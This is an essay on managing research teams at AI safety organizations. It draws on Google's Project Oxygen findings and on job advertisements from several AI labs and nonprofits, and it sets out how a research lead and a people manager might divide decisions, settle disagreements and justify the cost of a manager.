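Google's engineers distrusted management, and in 2002 the company's founders got rid of engineering managers. The change lasted only a few months because too many people took their expense reports and quarrels straight to Larry Page, one of the founders (Garvin, 2013, *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management*).

In 2009 Google's analysts began a study called Project Oxygen, in which they tried to prove that managers don't matter. They rated managers by their performance reviews and their staff's opinions of them in the annual survey, then compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Even the low scorers were doing fairly well. But the high scorers had lost fewer people in 2008, and their staff were happier with their careers and work-life balance. A manager's quality was also a better predictor of whether people stayed than seniority, performance, tenure or promotions.

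People who moved from a bottom-quarter manager to a top-quarter one performed better, according to the World Economic Forum's *The 9 habits of the best managers according to Google's HR boss* (2015). Economists use the same kind of comparison to measure the effect of managers. However, if performance was measured by reviews, the new managers may simply have rated people more generously.

The analysts then tried to find out what the best managers did. They interviewed high and low scorers without either side knowing how the manager had scored, and spent months sorting thousands of comments from surveys, reviews and award nominations. They found eight behaviours. A good manager:

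- coaches people well
- gives the team freedom and doesn't micromanage
- cares about people's success and wellbeing
- is productive and focused on results
- listens and shares information
- helps with careers
- has a clear vision and strategy for the team
- has the technical skills to advise the team

Google later expanded the list to include working well with other parts of the company and making strong decisions. Google warns in *Identify what makes a great manager* that the list might not suit other organizations. The list partly reflects what staff like in a manager, because staff opinions helped decide who counted as good. A research lead who stops a popular but hopeless project may be doing the job well and still get poor ratings from staff that month.

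### Surveys, courses and rising ratings

In June 2010 Google began asking staff to rate their managers on specific activities, such as giving regular feedback they could act on. It promised to use the results only to help managers improve, and it ran the surveys in different months from performance reviews. Each manager got a report with scores, comments and suggestions, which might include a class on feedback for someone who scored low on coaching. One sales director learned that a person she saw every day didn't think they had regular one-to-one meetings. An alignment lead who sits next to the team could easily make the same mistake.

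Google expanded the courses in 2011. It offered new managers a two-hour workshop and ran longer courses of three two-day modules over six months. It also held panel discussions with high-scoring managers, emailed tips to new ones, and rewrote the criteria for its management award to match the eight behaviours.

Between 2010 and 2012, the median share of favourable answers rose from 83% to 88%. The lowest-scoring managers improved most, especially at coaching and career development. One vice president's share rose from 46% to 86% within two surveys after he changed how he communicated and told his team more about the long-term strategy.

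These figures don't prove that the training worked, because Garvin reports no comparison with managers who didn't receive it. Some managers left between 2010 and 2012 and others joined. Staff had also learned what Google considered good management, which may have changed how they answered. Google introduced the reports, courses, emails and new award criteria within a few years of one another, so even if the programme worked, the courses may have contributed very little.

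Chance probably accounts for part of the large gains among low scorers, since bad luck in one survey tends not to last. On a team of five, one person changing an answer moves the score on that question by 20 points. But chance can't explain why the median rose, because lucky managers' scores fall as unlucky managers' scores recover. The vice president's first score covered his first six months at Google, when he would have been learning anyway.

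Google could have settled much of this by surveying every team but giving reports and courses to a randomly chosen half of its managers in the first year. That still wouldn't have shown whether teams got more done. Garvin says the link between the ratings and productivity is unclear, and that even Google's statisticians find it hard to establish.

Another Google manager wondered whether a manager with a 95% rating was avoiding difficult conversations. The analysts checked whether staff punished managers for poor performance reviews, and found that changes in people's reviews explained less than 1% of the variation in how they rated their managers. This suggests that giving poor formal reviews does little to lower a manager's rating, but it doesn't show whether highly rated managers avoid difficult conversations.

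It also dates from 2011, when the ratings had no consequences, but now they do. According to Google (2024), managers set expectations for themselves at the start of each year, get feedback from their own boss every quarter and from their team once a year, and have their management assessed in the year-end review. Google's *Building manager capability at scale* (2025) adds that this assessment counts towards promotion. Managers therefore have more reason to improve, but also more reason to keep everyone happy before the survey. New managers get an induction and basic training, and can also have one-to-one coaching and join groups where managers discuss common problems.

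A small alignment organization can copy the survey at almost no cost. *Give feedback to managers* lists Google's 13 statements, which cover topics such as clear goals, useful feedback, and keeping the team on its priorities even when that means turning down other projects. None directly covers the choice of research projects, so an alignment team should add one or two, such as "My lead stops projects that aren't working". Google gives managers a report only if at least three people reply. It also finds that managers who discuss their results openly with the team tend to score higher later, though these managers may have been better to begin with.

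Google's basic course for new and aspiring managers is now also open to everyone, as Glaser (2025) announced in *Amplify your leadership skills with Google People Management Essentials*.

### Management support at AI organizations

AI organizations have disclosed much less, mostly in job advertisements. These are good evidence of what an employer wants someone to do, but weaker evidence that the programme already exists. None of the programmes below has public results.

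OpenAI had a head of learning, development and coaching by 2025, when it advertised for a *Senior Program Manager, Manager Development*. It called manager development a critical focus, especially for technical and emerging leaders, in areas including AI research. In 2026 it advertised for an *L&D Specialist, Manager Development* to help run live sessions, write templates and toolkits for managers, and organize coaching by outside providers. So at least some OpenAI managers get both courses and coaching, but it isn't clear whether a researcher who has just taken over a team of five would get them.

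Anthropic seems to have started later. Its 2026 advertisement, *Lead, Talent Development & Enablement*, was for one of the first specialists on a new team focused on managers, from first-timers to executives. The plans included workshops, offsites and learning tools built on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted first versions within days or weeks. Working at that speed makes it easy to drop a bad session, but it takes months to find out whether a good one has changed how people manage.

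The job paid $230,000 to $295,000. The midpoint of that range would pay for about 1,300 coaching calls with Lynette Bye, at her listed price of $200 each. A company with hundreds of managers can justify such a hire, but a nonprofit with six leads would do better to buy coaching and places on courses.

Google DeepMind has a head of leadership development. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Leadership Development Partner* on a fixed-term contract to design and expand its leadership programmes. It wanted someone who could measure the programmes' impact, and its own staff could apply for the job as a secondment. Others in its human resources department coach senior leaders, and the team described in *People Experience & Delivery Partner* gives managers everyday advice. Google owns DeepMind, so DeepMind's managers can probably take Google's courses too.

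The UK AI Security Institute, which had about 250 staff in March 2026, puts more emphasis on feedback. Its advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* describes compulsory 360-degree feedback from managers, peers and direct reports, and panels that compare performance assessments across teams. The deputy director also oversees the development of line managers. The institute offered five days for learning and an annual learning budget with a 2025 post, *Software Engineering Manager, Platform*.

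The institute has also been open to applicants who are still learning to manage. Applicants for *Senior Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* (2026) needed experience in only one of line management, technical leadership and hiring, as long as they were keen to grow into the others. This is more realistic for a researcher than the two years of management experience that Anthropic has often required.

GovAI was introducing a layer of middle managers in autumn 2025 and said these managers needed support. Its People Operations Manager would make sure they got training and help them with conflicts and poor performance, while also handling onboarding, benefits and employment law in two countries. A team of three covers all of this, so training may well have to wait whenever something urgent comes up. GovAI gives the research managers on its London fellowships £5,000 a year for professional development, enough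 for about 33 of Bye's coaching calls.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, advertised in August 2026 for a Head of People to build "the practices that make managers effective". These include quarterly performance reviews, professional development, and making sure nobody is surprised to hear that their work isn't good enough.

Most of these programmes are for managers in general, so a lead who needs help with research taste will still have to get it from more senior researchers.

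### What the research lead and the manager each decide

Employers can also give part of the lead's job to a manager. Anthropic's job ads for managers on its interpretability and alignment teams suggest roughly the following division of work.

| Decision | Research lead | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Usually decides | Advises, and sometimes shares the decision |
| Plan for the next few months | Sets the scientific priorities | Turns them into goals and checks progress |
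| Hiring | Judges research ability | Finds candidates and runs the process |
| Feedback | Comments on the science | Coaches people on their work and careers |
| Performance reviews | Gives an opinion of the research | Carries out the review |
| Relations with other teams | Discusses shared research | Arranges cooperation and reports progress |

The division of work between manager and research lead varies, even within Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 advertisement for the interpretability post that the manager would not be primarily responsible for the research direction. In a later version, it listed direction first among the manager and the lead's shared work, and described the lead as an individual contributor, which normally means someone who manages no one. The manager in *Team Manager, Alignment Finetuning* (2025) helps develop the roadmap and takes ownership of the team's output.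 The manager in *Research Manager, Biological Safety* (2026) also sets the technical direction. A researcher offered either role therefore has reason to ask who will be responsible for the results.

The AI Security Institute expected the manager of its alignment team to coach people and recruit particular experts the team wanted. This left Geoffrey Irving, who led the research, free for work that few others could do. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he says that he first spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough). By the end, he spent about 20% of it on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's other research. Because the alignment team had so little of his time, its manager had to know the science well enough to tell which questions needed him.

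Elsewhere the institute makes one person responsible for scientific, strategic and managerial leadership, as in the *Workstream Lead* posts it advertised in August 2026. Candidates had to spend 30 to 45 minutes presenting their vision for a line of research. The institute also looked at their experience of leading teams, but it set no equivalent exercise in managing people, such as a practice conversation with someone whose project is failing. That makes it easier for a strong strategist who manages badly to get the job.

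Some organizations give the planning to a third person. The AI Security Institute sought a technical programme manager in August 2026 to keep its research on cyber and autonomous systems rigorous and fast. An OpenAI Research Program Manager works inside a research team, and OpenAI's programme managers cover areas including alignment and safety.

GovAI's staff research manager has less authority than a line manager usually does. GovAI had about 15 full-time researchers in 2025 and expected more than 25 within a year or two. The research manager arranges mentors for new researchers, helps them set goals and tracks their progress. They also meet regularly with the research scholars, who stay for a year. They make sure that researchers get good advice on choosing projects, which may come from other people. This arrangement suits an organization where researchers largely run their own projects,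 but a researcher with a mentor, a research manager and a director could get a different opinion from each without getting a decision.

GovAI separates the roles more clearly in its fellowships, where supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work and research managers for goals and timelines. The roles still overlap. For example, if a fellow is three weeks late because the question is too broad, a new timeline won't help until the supervisor has narrowed the question.

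FAR.AI needs fewer managers because one person works across several teams. The *Research Lead* (2026) sets a direction, mentors researchers and still runs experiments. The *Head of Engineering (Research)* builds the systems for managing people and projects as the organization grows from three research teams to five and from 15 technical staff to 30.

### Settling disagreements

None of these organizations has said publicly who decides when the research lead and the manager disagree. Suppose Lena leads a team's research and Omar manages the team. A surprising result comes in on Friday, and Lena wants Sam to drop his project and start following up the result on Monday. Omar knows that Sam has a paper due in three weeks, has worked the last two weekends, and was promised first authorship by Lena.

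Lena and Omar are disagreeing about two different things. Lena is the better judge of whether the new result matters more than Sam's paper, and Omar of what the team can fairly ask of Sam and whether he might leave if Lena breaks her promise. Once they separate the two questions, they may find that someone else can start on the new result or that it can wait three weeks, and they could also ask Sam.

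If they still disagree, someone has to have the last word, and it is much easier to agree on who that is before the argument starts. A lead and a manager could spend an hour in their first week going through the decisions that are likely to recur:

- starting or stopping a project
- moving someone from one project to another
- making a job offer
- moving a deadline
- promoting someone or letting them go

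It seems sensible for the lead to decide on projects and the manager on workload and performance. A job offer should probably need both of them to agree, since a hiring mistake is hard to undo. Anything they can't settle within a day or two should go to the person they both report to. Sam should then hear one decision, whoever made it. If they give him different instructions, he'll do what he prefers or what the more powerful one wants.

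### When the split fails

The arrangement can break down over feedback. If Lena thinks Sam's experiments are careless, she may leave it to Omar to tell him, because managing people is Omar's job. Omar can't explain what was wrong with the experiments, so Sam learns that Lena is unhappy but not what to do about it. Lena has to tell Sam herself, though Omar can help her prepare.

Performance reviews are difficult for a similar reason. When a project has produced nothing for six months, a manager without much research experience can't tell whether the problem was hard or the work was poor. If Omar only passes on Lena's opinion, she is the real line manager, but she doesn't have the regular meetings she would need to judge fairly. He can reduce the problem by asking two or three other researchers who know the work.

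A split also means that the lead never learns to manage. That does no harm while the manager stays, but a lead who has left every difficult conversation to someone else for three years will be badly prepared to run a team alone.

Losing the research lead can be worse. Irving announced in 2026 that he would leave the institute to start a nonprofit alignment organization, though he planned to stay on as an adviser. A good manager can keep a team together through such a change, since everyone can still turn to the same person about their work and career. But a manager hired to look after people can't be expected to supply a new research agenda, so the institute should know in advance who could take over the research direction.

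Finally, a second person costs money. Suppose that a lead with eight people gives up half of her own research when she does everything herself, but only a quarter when she has a full-time manager. If she produces twice as much as a typical researcher, the team gets back

0.25 × 2 = 0.5

of a researcher's output. But the organization could have hired another researcher instead of the manager, so it is still half a researcher short. To make up for that, the manager has to raise the output of the other eight by

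0.5 / 8 = 6.25%

which is about the value of a manager one standard deviation better than average. If two such teams share a manager, each pays for only half of one, and the research that the leads get back already covers the cost. A small organization that wants to split the job should therefore probably start with one manager for two teams.
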